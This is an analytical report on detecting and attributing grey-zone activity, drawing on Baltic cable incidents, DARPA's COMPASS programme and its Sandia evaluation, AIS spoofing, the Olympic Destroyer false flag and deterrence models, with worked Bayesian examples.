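Two fibre-optic cables broke in the Baltic on 17 and 18 November 2024, one between Finland and Germany and the other between Lithuania and Sweden. The Chinese-flagged bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* had left a Russian port shortly before and had apparently dragged its anchor through the area. Germany immediately called the breaks sabotage, according to Babel's *Lithuania stops investigating cable damage in the Baltic Sea*.

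The ship then lay for several weeks in the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, with Danish, German and Swedish coastguard boats around it. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, the coastguards were waiting for China to let police and prosecutors aboard. *What the Yi Peng 3 cable-cutting incident reveals about China-Russia relations* (Andersson, Jerdén and von Sydow, 2025) recounts that Swedish police could only observe when a Chinese team came to investigate in late December.

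Sweden's accident investigators concluded in April 2025 that they could not tell whether the crew had acted deliberately. The Maritime Executive's *Swedish Report Fails to Find Evidence of Sabotage by Chinese Bulker* (2025) describes their two scenarios: the crew released the anchor to damage seabed infrastructure, or it came loose because they had not secured it properly. The investigators noted, in favour of an accident, that heavy seas could have started the anchor running out. The ship also never slowed down, although a crew releasing an anchor on purpose would naturally have slowed to protect themselves and the ship. But parts that a runaway anchor might have damaged were intact.

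The investigators had no access to the ship's electronic records, and officials sat in on their interviews with the crew. The investigators also thought someone might have replaced some equipment covers before they came aboard.

The main objection to the accident scenario is that the ship dragged its anchor for a day and a half, over about 180 nautical miles (330 km). Lloyd's List's *‘Rushed’ Swedish investigation says no evidence bulker deliberately damaged cable* quotes an expert who calls it "highly implausible" that the crew failed to notice. The long drag is strong evidence that the crew knew the anchor was down, but weaker evidence that they dropped it deliberately, because a crew could let an anchor fall through carelessness, discover it later and carry on anyway.

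### The *Eagle S*

A similar distinction mattered in the *Eagle S* case. The tanker had already damaged one cable when Finnish authorities contacted it at 3:20 p.m. on Christmas Day 2024. The crew falsely answered that both anchors were up and secured, and the ship cut four more cables before armed units boarded it by helicopter.

The Helsinki District Court declined jurisdiction because it classed the episode as an "incident of navigation" under the law of the sea. ABC Color's *Tribunal de apelación de Finlandia ordena reabrir el juicio contra el petrolero* (2026) says the court found negligence, not sabotage. The Court of Appeal mostly overturned that decision on 27 August 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Has the Eagle Landed?* (2026). Martin reports that the appeal judges accepted that the anchor could have dropped by accident at first, but held that the crew's conduct after the authorities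 contacted them could not have been accidental.

The appeal judges sent the case back to the District Court, and the defendants have asked the Supreme Court for leave to appeal. No court has yet decided whether they are guilty, so it is still unsettled whether anyone dropped the anchor on purpose, why the crew gave a false answer, and whether a government was involved. Officials from several countries around the Baltic and North Seas told Martin's publication that their governments were growing more confident that the Baltic breaks were accidents and that the Kremlin did not direct them.

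Diaz, by contrast, counts Estlink 2 and at least eleven telecommunications cables among the damage from a Russian campaign. The estimated base rate depends on which account is right. If hostile passages were only a tenth as common as in the worked example, an alert would be right about 0.2% of the time. By the thresholds in the table, the coastal state should then still radio the tanker but no longer send the patrol boat.

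### The *Fitburg*

The evidence of intent is strongest for the *Fitburg*, the cargo ship that damaged two data cables on 31 December 2025. Finnish coastguards narrowed three possible ships down to this one within hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident*. They saw it moving with its anchor down and ordered it to stop.

Mediafax's *Un căpitan rus, condamnat la închisoare după ce nava sa a distrus* reports that the defence argued a technical fault could have put the anchor in the water without the crew knowing. The Helsinki District Court rejected this in November 2026. Perälä writes that the ship had left St Petersburg with its anchors raised, and that a drag mark on the seabed followed its course as far as the edge of Russian waters. Helsinki Times' *Fitburg captain and boatswain sentenced to prison over Baltic Sea cable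 damage* adds that the anchor's locking mechanism worked. The boatswain, who was in charge of the deck equipment, also helped keep the ship dragging its anchor for about two hours after the authorities first made contact. The captain received three and a half years in prison and the boatswain two years and ten months.

The judges unanimously found that both men knew the anchor was dragging and let the ship continue. Accounts differ on how the anchor reached the seabed. Helsinki Times reports a finding that someone lowered it before the ship left Russian waters, while Perälä says it either fell or was lowered. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain gave the order or that the boatswain took part. The verdict therefore supports the conclusion that two seamen caused the damage deliberately, but not that anyone planned or sponsored it.

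In both Finnish cases, some of the strongest evidence against the crew came from what they did after the authorities called them. This is a reason to call early, even when hostility is very unlikely.

### Why developers lack reliable examples

Training software to detect hostile ships requires past voyages with correct labels, and these cases show how hard those labels are to get. The *Vezhen* can be labelled innocent, and the *Fitburg* can be labelled hostile at least until the appeal. The *Yi Peng 3* and the *Eagle S* still have no settled label after nearly two years. Leaving them out would restrict the training data to the clearest cases, but the software will mostly have to judge unclear ones. Labelling them as hostile would teach the model to recognise whatever made officials suspicious.

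The same difficulty affects testing. Suppose a detector flagged the *Yi Peng 3*, the *Eagle S* and the *Fitburg*. If all three ships were hostile, every alert was right, but if only the *Fitburg* was, two were false alarms. The developer cannot tell whether the detector is excellent or poor without first establishing which ships were hostile, which the investigators could not do.

There are also too few cases to measure a detection rate precisely. If a busy cable has two hostile passages a year, collecting ten examples would take five years, even if investigators correctly identified every one. A detector that caught nine of those ten would have a measured detection rate of 90%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

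Examples of innocent voyages are plentiful but not entirely reliable, because developers usually assume that a voyage was innocent if nothing broke. The *Fitburg* dragged its anchor chain over nine cables and a gas pipeline but damaged only two of the cables, which the court attributed to chance. If nothing had broken, the voyage might have been labelled as ordinary traffic in a training set.

More data from the same sensors would not resolve the disputes over intent. The Finnish courts relied on what the crew told the authorities and on whether the anchor's lock worked, which a ship's track does not show.

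Developers can get more reliable labels if they train software to detect a dragging anchor instead of a hostile crew. Divers and underwater cameras can confirm a drag mark on the seabed, and investigators established that the *Yi Peng 3* had dragged its anchor even though they could not say why. The coastguard could use a detector trained this way to decide when to order a captain to raise his anchor, although it could not identify a saboteur.

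## Linking incidents and inferring an adversary's intent

An alert about the tanker concerns one ship on one night. To judge what the ship's owners or a government behind them might want, analysts compare its passage with other events, such as a break-in at the cable company or a threatening speech the week before. Software for this job turns reports into short standard records, groups records that could belong to one plan, and estimates how well each possible plan explains them.

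### From reports to lines of effort

The usual record names an actor, an action and an object, along with a date and a place. One week in the coastal state might produce these:

| Actor | Action | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | breaks into | cable company's network |
| Large state | condemns | coastal state's ship inspections |
| Storm | cuts power to | port |
| Tanker | switches off | its transponder |
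| Tanker | slows down over | data cable |

Researchers already used a scheme called CAMEO to code geopolitical events. *The Grey Zone Test Range Integrated Urban Simulation Environment* (Kelic, Beyeler and colleagues, 2020) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, extended it for grey-zone work. The extended version, CAMEO+, also covers non-military acts, damage to infrastructure and natural events. It includes natural events because a storm, rather than sabotage, may have caused a blackout.

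Coding incident reports lets software search thousands of them at once, but a careless choice of verb can assume hostile intent. If radar shows a tanker slowing down over a cable and the report is coded as "Tanker threatens cable" instead of "Tanker slows down over cable", software that later searches for threats will count the record as evidence of one.

The software then sorts the records into lines of effort, which are groups of related tasks that an actor carries out in pursuit of a goal. One called "cut the coastal state's communications" might include breaking into the cable company, mapping the cables and dragging an anchor. Kelic and colleagues define a line of effort by the kinds of action to expect, leaving their timing and details open. A strategy may combine several lines, sometimes requiring one to come before another. Many events fit more than one line. For example, a criminal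 gang seeking a ransom might also break into the cable company.

An actor choosing from ten lines of effort has 1,024 possible strategies, and four such actors have about a trillion possible combinations of strategies. Developers therefore often give the software a library of plausible strategies to compare with events. If the adversary's real plan is missing from the library, the software will probably report the nearest plan in it, or none at all.

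### Weighing rival explanations of the tanker

The Bayesian method used earlier to separate hostile from innocent ships also works with several explanations. For each one, the software multiplies its current probability by the chance of seeing the new event if that explanation were true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

p(explanation | event) = p(explanation) × p(event | explanation) / sum of these products for all explanations

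After the alert, the probability that the tanker was hostile was about 1.2%. Suppose the rest divides between a captain hiding a sanctioned cargo (58.8%) and a breakdown (40%). The coastal state then learns that someone broke into the cable company's network two days before the tanker passed. The next morning, a satellite image shows the tanker moored to another ship and pumping oil across. With invented chances for both events, the probabilities change as follows:

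| Explanation | After the alert | Chance of a break-in | After the break-in | Chance of an oil transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 1.2% | 20% | 19.5% | 2% | 2.0% |
| Hidden cargo | 58.8% | 1% | 47.9% | 40% | 96.4% |
| Breakdown | 40.0% | 1% | 32.6% | 1% | 1.6% |

The oil transfer is suspicious, but it lowers the probability of sabotage from 19.5% to 2% because smuggling explains it far better. A system that only scored how suspicious each event looked would have raised the probability instead.

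The table may overstate how strongly the break-in points to sabotage. Its 1% chance in an innocent week is correct only if analysts had decided beforehand to check for that kind of incident. Suppose they instead looked through 50 kinds of incident, each with a 1% chance of happening in any given week, until one seemed to fit. The chance of finding at least one by coincidence is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Even if a sabotage campaign always produced such an incident, finding one would raise the probability of sabotage only from 1.2% to about 3%. This calculation supports CSIS's warning about cherry-picking.

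The table also leaves out explanations that nobody thought of. For example, the crew may have been surveying the cable for an attack next year, but that explanation has no row, so no evidence can raise its probability. Analysts can reserve a few percent of the probability for "something else", but they must then guess how likely each event would be under an explanation they have not specified.

### What DARPA set out to build

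DARPA's COMPASS programme (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios) was an attempt to automate this kind of reasoning for military staffs. In DARPA's *Making Gray-Zone Activity more Black and White* (2018), the programme manager, Fotis Barlos, explained that the military's usual cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting works badly in the grey zone because the signals are usually too thin to support a conclusion and an adversary may have planted some of them. COMPASS would therefore recommend probes that might draw out clearer signals.

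The programme relied on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For each action open to the commander, the software would calculate how an adversary with a given goal would respond, then what the commander could do next, and so on. An action makes a useful probe if adversaries with different goals would respond to it differently.

Suppose that after the break-in, and before the satellite image, the coastal state radios the tanker and offers a tug. A captain with a failed engine accepts 80% of the time, while a smuggler or a saboteur accepts 10% of the time. If the captain accepts, the probability of a breakdown rises from 33% to 79% and that of sabotage falls to 6%. If he refuses, the probability of sabotage rises only from about 20% to 26%, because a smuggler is just as likely to refuse. The offer therefore helps identify a breakdown but doesn't help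 tell a saboteur from a smuggler.

Barlos divided the problem into finding out what the adversary wants and then working out where, when and how it will act. A year later, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) broke the work into tools that would model hostile activity, pick the most informative actions and track how much those actions reduced uncertainty. DARPA had budgeted about $10.5 million for the programme in the 2019 financial year and asked for $19.2 million for 2020, part of which it planned to spend on handling adversaries who adapt their behaviour.

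### A simulated city with four adversaries

Testing such software requires cases in which the adversary's goal is known, which is seldom true of real grey-zone activity. Sandia therefore built COMPASSville, a simulated city of about 480,000 people. It set the city on the site of Hargeisa in Somaliland, a territory that broke away from Somalia, but changed the details so that knowing the real place would not help the teams.

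The simulation linked models of electric power, food, fuel and transport with a model of public opinion. A fuel shortage could stop generators and buses, and people who feared a shortage made it worse by buying more fuel. Power equipment also failed at random. As in a real city, a blackout in COMPASSville might therefore come from an attack, a worn part or a lack of diesel.

Sandia wrote two scripts, each covering a year. In the first, China wants land for a naval base and tries to make Somaliland more dependent on its support. Somalia obstructs Somaliland's independence, while Russia and the armed group al-Shabaab pursue their own interests. In the second, China has its base and permission to explore for minerals. It finds beryllium, a strategic metal, and hides the discovery. When Somaliland's government finds out and cancels the agreement, China tries to punish the government and win back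 the mining rights. Somalia and al-Shabaab disrupt the mining, and Russia and the United States each lobby for their own mining company.

The writers surrounded these plots with noise, such as concerts, sports events and sandstorms, and with misleading reports they called "tease" information. Some teases diverted the reader from the correct explanation, while others reinforced the main story. Sandia could adjust the mixture to make the task easier or harder.

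Four teams of developers received this material as news banners, security bulletins, opinion polls and trending hashtags. The events also came already coded in CAMEO+, which made the task easier than real intelligence work, where software has to extract the actor and the action from messy reports that may contradict one another.

### The trial in Hawaii

In December 2019, staff at the headquarters of US Indo-Pacific Command tried three prototypes over three days. According to DARPA (2020), the prototypes came from Raytheon BBN Technologies, Systems Technology Research and Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories. The staff received ten simulated days of events and had to work out each actor's lines of effort in as few of those days as possible. The software proposed several hypotheses and showed the evidence for each, and the staff judged the hypotheses.

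DARPA lists the four actors as a nation state, its proxy, a terrorist actor and a background actor, but Kelic and colleagues list a near-peer adversary, a smaller state and two violent extremist organisations. They say Sandia built the story from the command's own exercise material and deliberately varied the difficulty. One actor used very consistent tactics and was easy to detect, another acted more subtly, and a third could be found only by inference. The fourth played a minor part. The trial used a reduced simulator that left out the models of infrastructure, public opinion and social media.

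Joseph Musacchia, an Air Force colonel at the command, said COMPASS had the potential to be extremely useful. DARPA said the main benefit was introducing the staff to a new tool, and it published no accuracy scores. The trial is therefore evidence that some officers liked the software, but it does not establish that they made better judgements with it than they would have by reading the reports.

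### What the Sandia evaluation found

Sandia ran the formal evaluation in COMPASSville. The evaluators defined a goal as a state of the city that an actor tries to bring about, and a strategy as the rules the actor follows to pursue it. Tens of thousands of variables described the city, so they reduced these to a few conditions that an adversary might care about, such as public support for the government. They divided each condition into a few levels and marked whether each combination of levels satisfied the adversary's goal.

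In a hypothetical case, 6 of 18 combinations satisfy the adversary, and a team names 4 combinations, of which 3 are correct. Its precision, the share of its answers that are right, is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the correct combinations that it found, is 3 out of 6, or 50%. Its accuracy is 14 out of 18, or 78%, because it correctly named 3 combinations and correctly left out 11. A team that named nothing would still have an accuracy of 67%, so the evaluators needed the other measures too.

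Three of the four teams met the criteria for accuracy and precision, and for recall on at least one kind of hypothesis. Kelic and colleagues based this finding on the hypotheses that the software produced in the last part of the simulated year. The fourth team's final estimates missed some of the criteria, although its method had produced high-scoring hypotheses early in the year. The published report gives neither the numerical thresholds nor the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test was or how narrowly the three teams passed.

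The evaluators found no tendency for probes to improve the hypotheses. They attributed this to the very short time the teams had to learn how probes worked in the simulator and how to interpret the responses, and did not see it as evidence against probing in general. They did criticize the software, which ideally would have detected that its probes were producing no useful information.

The scripts may also have contributed, since Sandia had written the adversaries' moves in advance. Its report lists adaptive adversaries as a possible extension. A probe could reveal or block a scripted action, but an adversary following a script probably had little freedom to react in a way that gave away its goal. If so, the evaluation barely tested the programme's main idea.

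Recall tended to improve over the year for some of the teams' software, but there was no other evidence that watching the city for longer improved the hypotheses. Every team started with the same information about which lines of effort each actor tended to pursue, and Kelic and colleagues suggest that the software may have relied too heavily on it.

The more weight the software gives its initial estimate of an actor's behaviour, the less new events change that estimate. Suppose it initially estimates that 80% of an actor's moves will be economic, and gives that estimate as much weight as 200 observed events. If the next 20 events are all network attacks, the estimate falls only to 160 out of 220, or 73%. If the initial estimate had the weight of only 20 events, it would fall to 40%.

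Kelic and colleagues also suggest that the simulation may never have contained enough information to identify the right hypothesis. They propose checking how the hypotheses changed over the year, as well as their scores. If the hypotheses hardly changed, that would suggest the starting information was given too much weight.

Until someone settles this, the three passing results are hard to interpret. If a team's hypotheses were about as good in January as in December, it may have passed largely because of what it knew before the first event. Such software could still be useful against a familiar adversary, but much less so for noticing that the adversary had changed its plan or that a new adversary had appeared.

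Each script and the Hawaii trial also contained a real campaign, so a tool that always reported one would have been right every time that a campaign existed. The tests were therefore poorly suited to measuring how often the software wrongly links unrelated accidents as parts of a campaign, which the coastal state would also need to know.

### Roff's objections and the later results

Two months after DARPA announced COMPASS, Roff (2018) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the agency might be asking for more than anyone could deliver. She objected that the project assumed that adversaries are rational, acting to get the most of what they value. DARPA had explicitly excluded theories of bias, irrationality and the limits of human judgement. Roff thought this could cause the system to miss novel strategies, and pointed out that what seems rational to one person can seem irrational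 to another.

The evaluation does not test this objection. Sandia gave its adversaries goals and assumed that they followed rules in pursuing them, so the adversaries largely fitted the assumption. The city's residents could hoard fuel out of fear, but the software's task was to identify the adversaries' goals. Real cases are less orderly. For example, the *Eagle S* crew's false answer about their anchors may have been part of a plan or an attempt to hide a mistake.

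Roff also expected the computation to be intractable. She argued that with so many possible actions and situations, a computer would either take too long or need such a simplified version of the problem that its answers were of little use. In the test, the COMPASS software produced hypotheses and most teams met the criteria, which counts against her fear that it would be too slow. Her concern about oversimplification remains, because Sandia had made the computation manageable by reducing the city to a few conditions with a few levels each. The programme also supplied a library of strategies to teams that had not written their own.

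Roff's point about models and prior knowledge has held up best. She argued that all this data would help only if the software's model of the environment was correct, and that building the system would take more prior knowledge than the project could supply. Sandia did supply prior knowledge, and its evaluators later suspected that the software relied on it too much. This supports Roff's argument but doesn't prove it, because a shortage of information in the simulation would also explain the result.

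Some of her other doubts remain open. She warned that the software might misread social media posts and text in languages other than English, but the teams received events that Sandia had already coded. She also doubted that human operators could resolve ambiguities in the output of software whose workings they could not see, and the Hawaii trial produced no published measurements of whether they could.

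### How a probe can look hostile

Sandia's list of probes includes harmless actions such as monitoring a building, surveying residents and repairing a power line. It also includes breaking equipment, removing fuel from the market, running a media campaign and launching a cyberattack. The teams could use all of these, although the scripts mainly used the disruptive ones for the adversaries' moves. The simulator handled a team's probe and an adversary's attack the same way.

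A foreign government would have the same difficulty. If a patrol aircraft from the coastal state flies low over the tanker to see how the crew reacts, the large state can see the low flight but not the purpose that makes it a probe. Many military probes would also count as provocations under the American lexicon, because they are mainly meant to elicit a response.

Probes also involve a trade-off between information and risk. A friendly radio call is unlikely to alarm anyone, but a saboteur can answer it politely and reveal nothing. A patrol boat that cuts across the tanker's bow forces a clearer reaction, but the software may then mistake a frightened crew's flight, or an escort sent to protect the ship, for evidence of hostile intent. To avoid this, its model has to include how an innocent crew and a nervous government would respond to the same probe.

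DARPA recognized that probes could provoke an adversary, and Sandia's stated aim was for them to clarify the adversary's goals "without provoking unwanted reactions". But the adversaries in the evaluation followed a script and could hardly be provoked, so the evaluation could not measure how well the software avoided provocation.

### Detecting coordinated influence campaigns

Linking is also a problem online, where one organiser may run hundreds of accounts made to look unrelated. Each post can seem ordinary, so investigators look for accounts that behave too much alike. They compare the links and images two accounts share, the posts both repeat, their wording and their timing. Software scores each pair of accounts for similarity, connects the pairs that score above a threshold and searches for dense clusters.

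Suppose 10,000 different links circulate in a week and two accounts each post 50 of them. If the accounts chose at random, they would have 50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 links in common on average. Thirty would be far too many for coincidence, especially if both accounts posted them within seconds of each other. But people don't choose links at random, and two readers of the same newspaper might easily post several of the same ones. Software therefore usually gives more weight to rare links than to popular ones.

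False alarms are a serious problem here too. A network of 100,000 accounts contains about five billion pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance would still link about 5,000 pairs. Looking for clusters helps, because a coincidence seldom links a whole group. But fans of a singer and members of a protest movement also post the same things at the same time, and they are coordinating openly and legally.

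A cluster suggests coordination but does not identify a sponsor. The people in Ghana and Nigeria whom Russia used in 2020 might have appeared as a cluster, but connecting them to Moscow would have required other evidence, such as payments.

In 2019, DARPA planned to extend COMPASS to influence campaigns, but COMPASSville was not built for detecting coordinated accounts. Its social media feed contained only ten trending hashtags and the number of times people had used them, so software could detect that a topic was spreading in the city but could not compare the accounts spreading it.

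### After COMPASS

DARPA now lists COMPASS as complete and names no successor or military user. In February 2025, however, it asked industry for proposals for Kallisti, a programme with similar aims that would help officials choose how to deter or encourage an adversary's actions (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Wanted*, 2025). DARPA's solicitation, *Kallisti* (2025), calls for an "algorithmic theory of mind", meaning software that models what an adversary believes, which risks it will accept and how it plans to reach its goals.

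Modelling beliefs addresses a gap in the tanker example, where the large state's response depends on what it thinks the patrol boat is doing. Kallisti is to last 30 months, in stages of 12, 6 and 12 months. Developers must meet each stage's targets before starting the next, so the programme would end in late 2027 at the earliest.

A later programme, DISCORD, focuses more on battlefield tactics. DARPA's *Disruption through intelligent strategies counter options and resilient defenses* describes a 24-month effort to give commanders tactical options that an adversary cannot accurately predict. If both sides adopted such tools, each would find it harder to infer the other's intent.

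### Tests of language models

Researchers have begun to study whether large language models can infer intent from behaviour. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026) tested whether OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 could spot a harmful member of a team of people and AI systems. The models saw one, five or ten rounds of behaviour. The researchers also varied whether the prompt contained expert examples of strategic lying and whether the model had to reason explicitly before answering. The number of rounds matters for a warning system because a model that needs ten may recognise an adversary only after the damage is done.

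The study warns that a classifier can reach high accuracy by calling everyone helpful, even though it detects no adversaries. Similarly, if the coastal state's software declared every ship innocent, it would be correct for 9,998 of the 10,000 yearly passages over the cable but miss both hostile ones.

*WGSR-Bench* (2025) uses wargames and divides the task in two. A model first infers an opponent's traits, such as risk tolerance or patience, from its past actions, and then predicts moves from traits it has been given. The paper notes that different motives can produce the same action. It suggests that inferring traits may be easier for language models than predicting moves, because inferring traits resembles recognising patterns in text, while predicting moves requires thinking ahead as the opponent would.

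Splitting the task is useful because a model could describe an opponent convincingly and still predict its next move badly. However, both tests involve players in a structured setting where researchers can check the answer. A model that does well on them may still struggle with a government that denies any involvement, acts through companies and proxies, and may not yet have decided what it wants.

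## How adversaries deceive detectors and adapt to them

An opponent who knows that software is watching can choose which evidence to leave.

Broadcasting a false position hides a ship better than switching off its AIS transponder, because a missing signal is itself a clue. In late February 2023, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away, according to Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that analyses ship-tracking data. Software that looked only for gaps in AIS tracks would not have flagged them.

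An opponent can also act in plain view but stay just under the threshold for an alert. A captain who knows the coastal state's stricter rule, which requires both ten minutes of silence and a speed below 6 knots, can cross at 6.5 knots or switch his transponder back on after nine minutes. If he doesn't know the rule, he can work it out by watching when the patrol boat comes. If he knows only that the limit on silence is between zero and 60 minutes, he can find it to within a minute in six harmless voyages by testing the middle of the remaining range each time.

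Adversaries plant false evidence to shift the blame to someone else. A saboteur might charter a ship from a company with ties to a third country, and a hacker might copy another group's code. The victim may then punish the wrong state or hesitate so long that it punishes nobody.

An opponent can provoke a response to something that never happened, for example by forging the track of a warship entering territorial waters. The forger can time this false alarm for when officers already expect an attack, whereas accidental false alarms occur at random.

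### Warships that were not there

In February 2021, public AIS data appeared to show nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how the analyst Bjorn Bergman and his colleagues then found a technical pattern that distinguished the forged messages from real ones, and used software to search a worldwide AIS database for it. The search flagged track segments for nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

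The analysts then compared some of these tracks with satellite images taken at the same time. For 15 ships from seven countries, the images showed no ship at the AIS position, confirming that the position was false. When the same ships were broadcasting normally, the images always showed a vessel in the right place. In one radar image, the 100-metre American survey ship *Bruce C. Heezen* was missing from its reported position, although two trawlers about a third of its length were visible nearby. AIS later showed the ship entering the Baltic only four days before it was actually off Virginia.

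Those 15 cases are convincing because the normal tracks were checked too. The other tracks are only suspected forgeries, because many did not coincide with a satellite pass. The search could find only forgeries that shared the pattern, so it might have missed any made with different software.

On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* sailing from Odessa in Ukraine to a naval base at Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, while witnesses and a live webcam placed both ships at the dock in Odessa. A system that trusted AIS without checking it would have concluded that two NATO warships were approaching a Russian base. A second commercial data feed might well have shown the same false positions, because tracking services share position data.

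On 23 June, *Defender* actually sailed through the disputed waters off Crimea, about 1.8 nautical miles inside the limit. Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots and dropped bombs in its path. Anyone who had begun dismissing AIS tracks near Crimea after the forgery four days earlier would have wrongly dismissed this real one. Global Fishing Watch notes that the ship's own broadcasts were useful because without them a false track could have shown it closer to shore or manoeuvring threateningly.

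Russia could presumably see that no British destroyer had reached Sevastopol. The greater danger was that the false track would mislead outsiders who rely on public data, or give someone a pretext for an attack. The analysts could not establish who made the tracks. In a radio interview carried by KENW (2021), Bergman said there was a focus on placing American and European warships around Crimea. But the search also turned up suspected false tracks of Russian warships entering Ukrainian and Polish waters, so the choice of ships does not establish who was responsible.

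### A forged fingerprint

Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It knocked out Wi-Fi and display screens and took down the website, so spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea, according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018).

Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky, a Russian security company, as saying that its automated in-house similarity system linked the malware to Lazarus, a hacking group tied to North Korea. The link came from the file's "Rich header", a hidden record of the tools used to build it. The header exactly matched known Lazarus files and no other file that Kaspersky had seen.

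Kaspersky's researchers began to doubt this result when they worked at an affected site in South Korea and found motives and methods that did not fit Lazarus. They checked whether the header fitted the program it was attached to. Securelist, the company's research site, reports that the header listed Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft toolset, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that toolset came out. The program's start-up code came from the 2010 version of Visual Studio. A comparable program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header, so someone must have copied in the Lazarus header.

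The researchers found another copy of the malware with a genuine header. Its timestamp suggests that the attackers compiled it less than two hours after they struck hotels in Pyeongchang, and they probably forgot to forge the header in their hurry.

Other clues pointed to different hacking groups. Talos, a security research group, reported that the malware shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, but that tool was built on Mimikatz, which anyone can download. The malware also contained a function for generating encryption keys that had previously appeared only in malware from APT10. Talos judged the evidence contradictory and warned against naming a culprit from software alone. Recorded Future observes that an analyst can measure exactly how much code two programs share, but interpreting the overlap takes expertise.

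Investigators made progress by looking beyond the destructive program. Kaspersky's team traced a control server in Argentina to a reseller in Bulgaria and a buyer who had apparently ordered it from Norway, as Securelist recounts. Michael Matonis, an analyst at the security company FireEye, studied the malicious documents the hackers had sent and identified the common tool used to make them. Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers* summarises how this work eventually led to a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

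In October 2020, two years and eight months after the attack, an American grand jury indicted six GRU officers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed the same service "with high confidence", SecurityWeek reports. An indictment is only an accusation, but the agreement between two governments and private investigators makes this attribution much stronger than the original match with Lazarus.

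The original match was misleading because it ruled out coincidence but not forgery. Suppose investigators begin with a 20% suspicion of Lazarus, and a real Lazarus attack would carry this header 90% of the time. If any other group's malware had only a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the match would make Lazarus more than 99.99% likely to be guilty. But if 5% of other attackers would forge the header, the probability is only

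0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

If one in five attackers would forge the fingerprint, the probability drops to 53%. A database of past malware can show how rare a fingerprint is, but it is little help in estimating how many attackers would now be willing to copy it.

### Why one aggressor emboldens the others

Russia's choice of North Korea as a cover fits the deterrence model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020). The model has one defender and several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets an opportunity to attack at a time. The defender then receives a noisy signal and decides whom, if anyone, to punish.

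The signal can mislead a defender in three ways. The defender can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its nuclear centrifuges and Iranians blamed faulty parts. The defender can also see an attack where there was none, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian break-in that was a test ordered by the party's Michigan branch. Finally, the defender can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, the United States attributed attacks on its military computers to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

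Let y be the defender's benefit from punishing an attacker, and set the extra cost of punishing an innocent one at 1. The defender punishes when

y > 1 − p(guilty | signal)

For example, if y is 0.3, the defender must be more than 70% sure. Each attacker attacks if its gain exceeds the increase in its risk of punishment, with the loss from punishment also set at 1.

Suppose two states, A and B, have the same number of opportunities to attack the coastal state's cable. The signal "looks like B" follows 60% of B's attacks and 20% of A's, and there are no false alarms. If each state attacks at 10% of its opportunities, three in four of these signals follow attacks by B. The coastal state is therefore 75% sure that B attacked, and it punishes B.

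If A now starts attacking at 30% of its opportunities, the same signal comes from A as often as from B, so the probability that B is guilty falls to 50%. B escapes punishment without changing anything, and can then attack at up to about 23% of its opportunities before the coastal state is again 70% sure that B is guilty.

One aggressive attacker emboldens the others because it draws suspicion away from them, so they can attack with less fear of punishment. A defender that concentrates on its one or two worst enemies may therefore encourage the rest, whose attacks then give those enemies better cover. For this reason, Baliga and colleagues criticise the American military's 2018 cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China.

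They also examine whom an attacker would choose to imitate. Other things equal, the best state to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect, identify and copy. A group therefore becomes more useful as a disguise as detectors recognise it more reliably. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hacking, and the Lazarus fingerprint was persuasive because it identified Lazarus so well.

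In the model, attackers gain nothing when the defender punishes someone else, so it explains why a state would hide behind another state but not why it might try to provoke a conflict between two others.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find several improvements that always strengthen deterrence in the model. Reducing false alarms makes every remaining signal more credible. Detecting more attacks helps if the defender can correctly attribute the newly detected attacks, or if they are no harder to attribute than those it already detected. The defender also does better to miss an attack than to detect it but be too unsure of the culprit to punish anyone, because such signals add confusion about everyone else.

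Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new detections are hard to attribute. In the researchers' example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure. Iran then improves its sensors and stops missing Israeli attacks, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi:

| | Missed | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
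| Israeli attacks, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israeli attacks, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi attacks, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the change, Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli is Israeli 76% of the time, so Iran retaliates after either kind of attack.

After the change, an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi only 38% of the time at those rates, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. That lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%, so Iran stops retaliating for those too. With no retaliation to deter it, Israel also attacks at every opportunity, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

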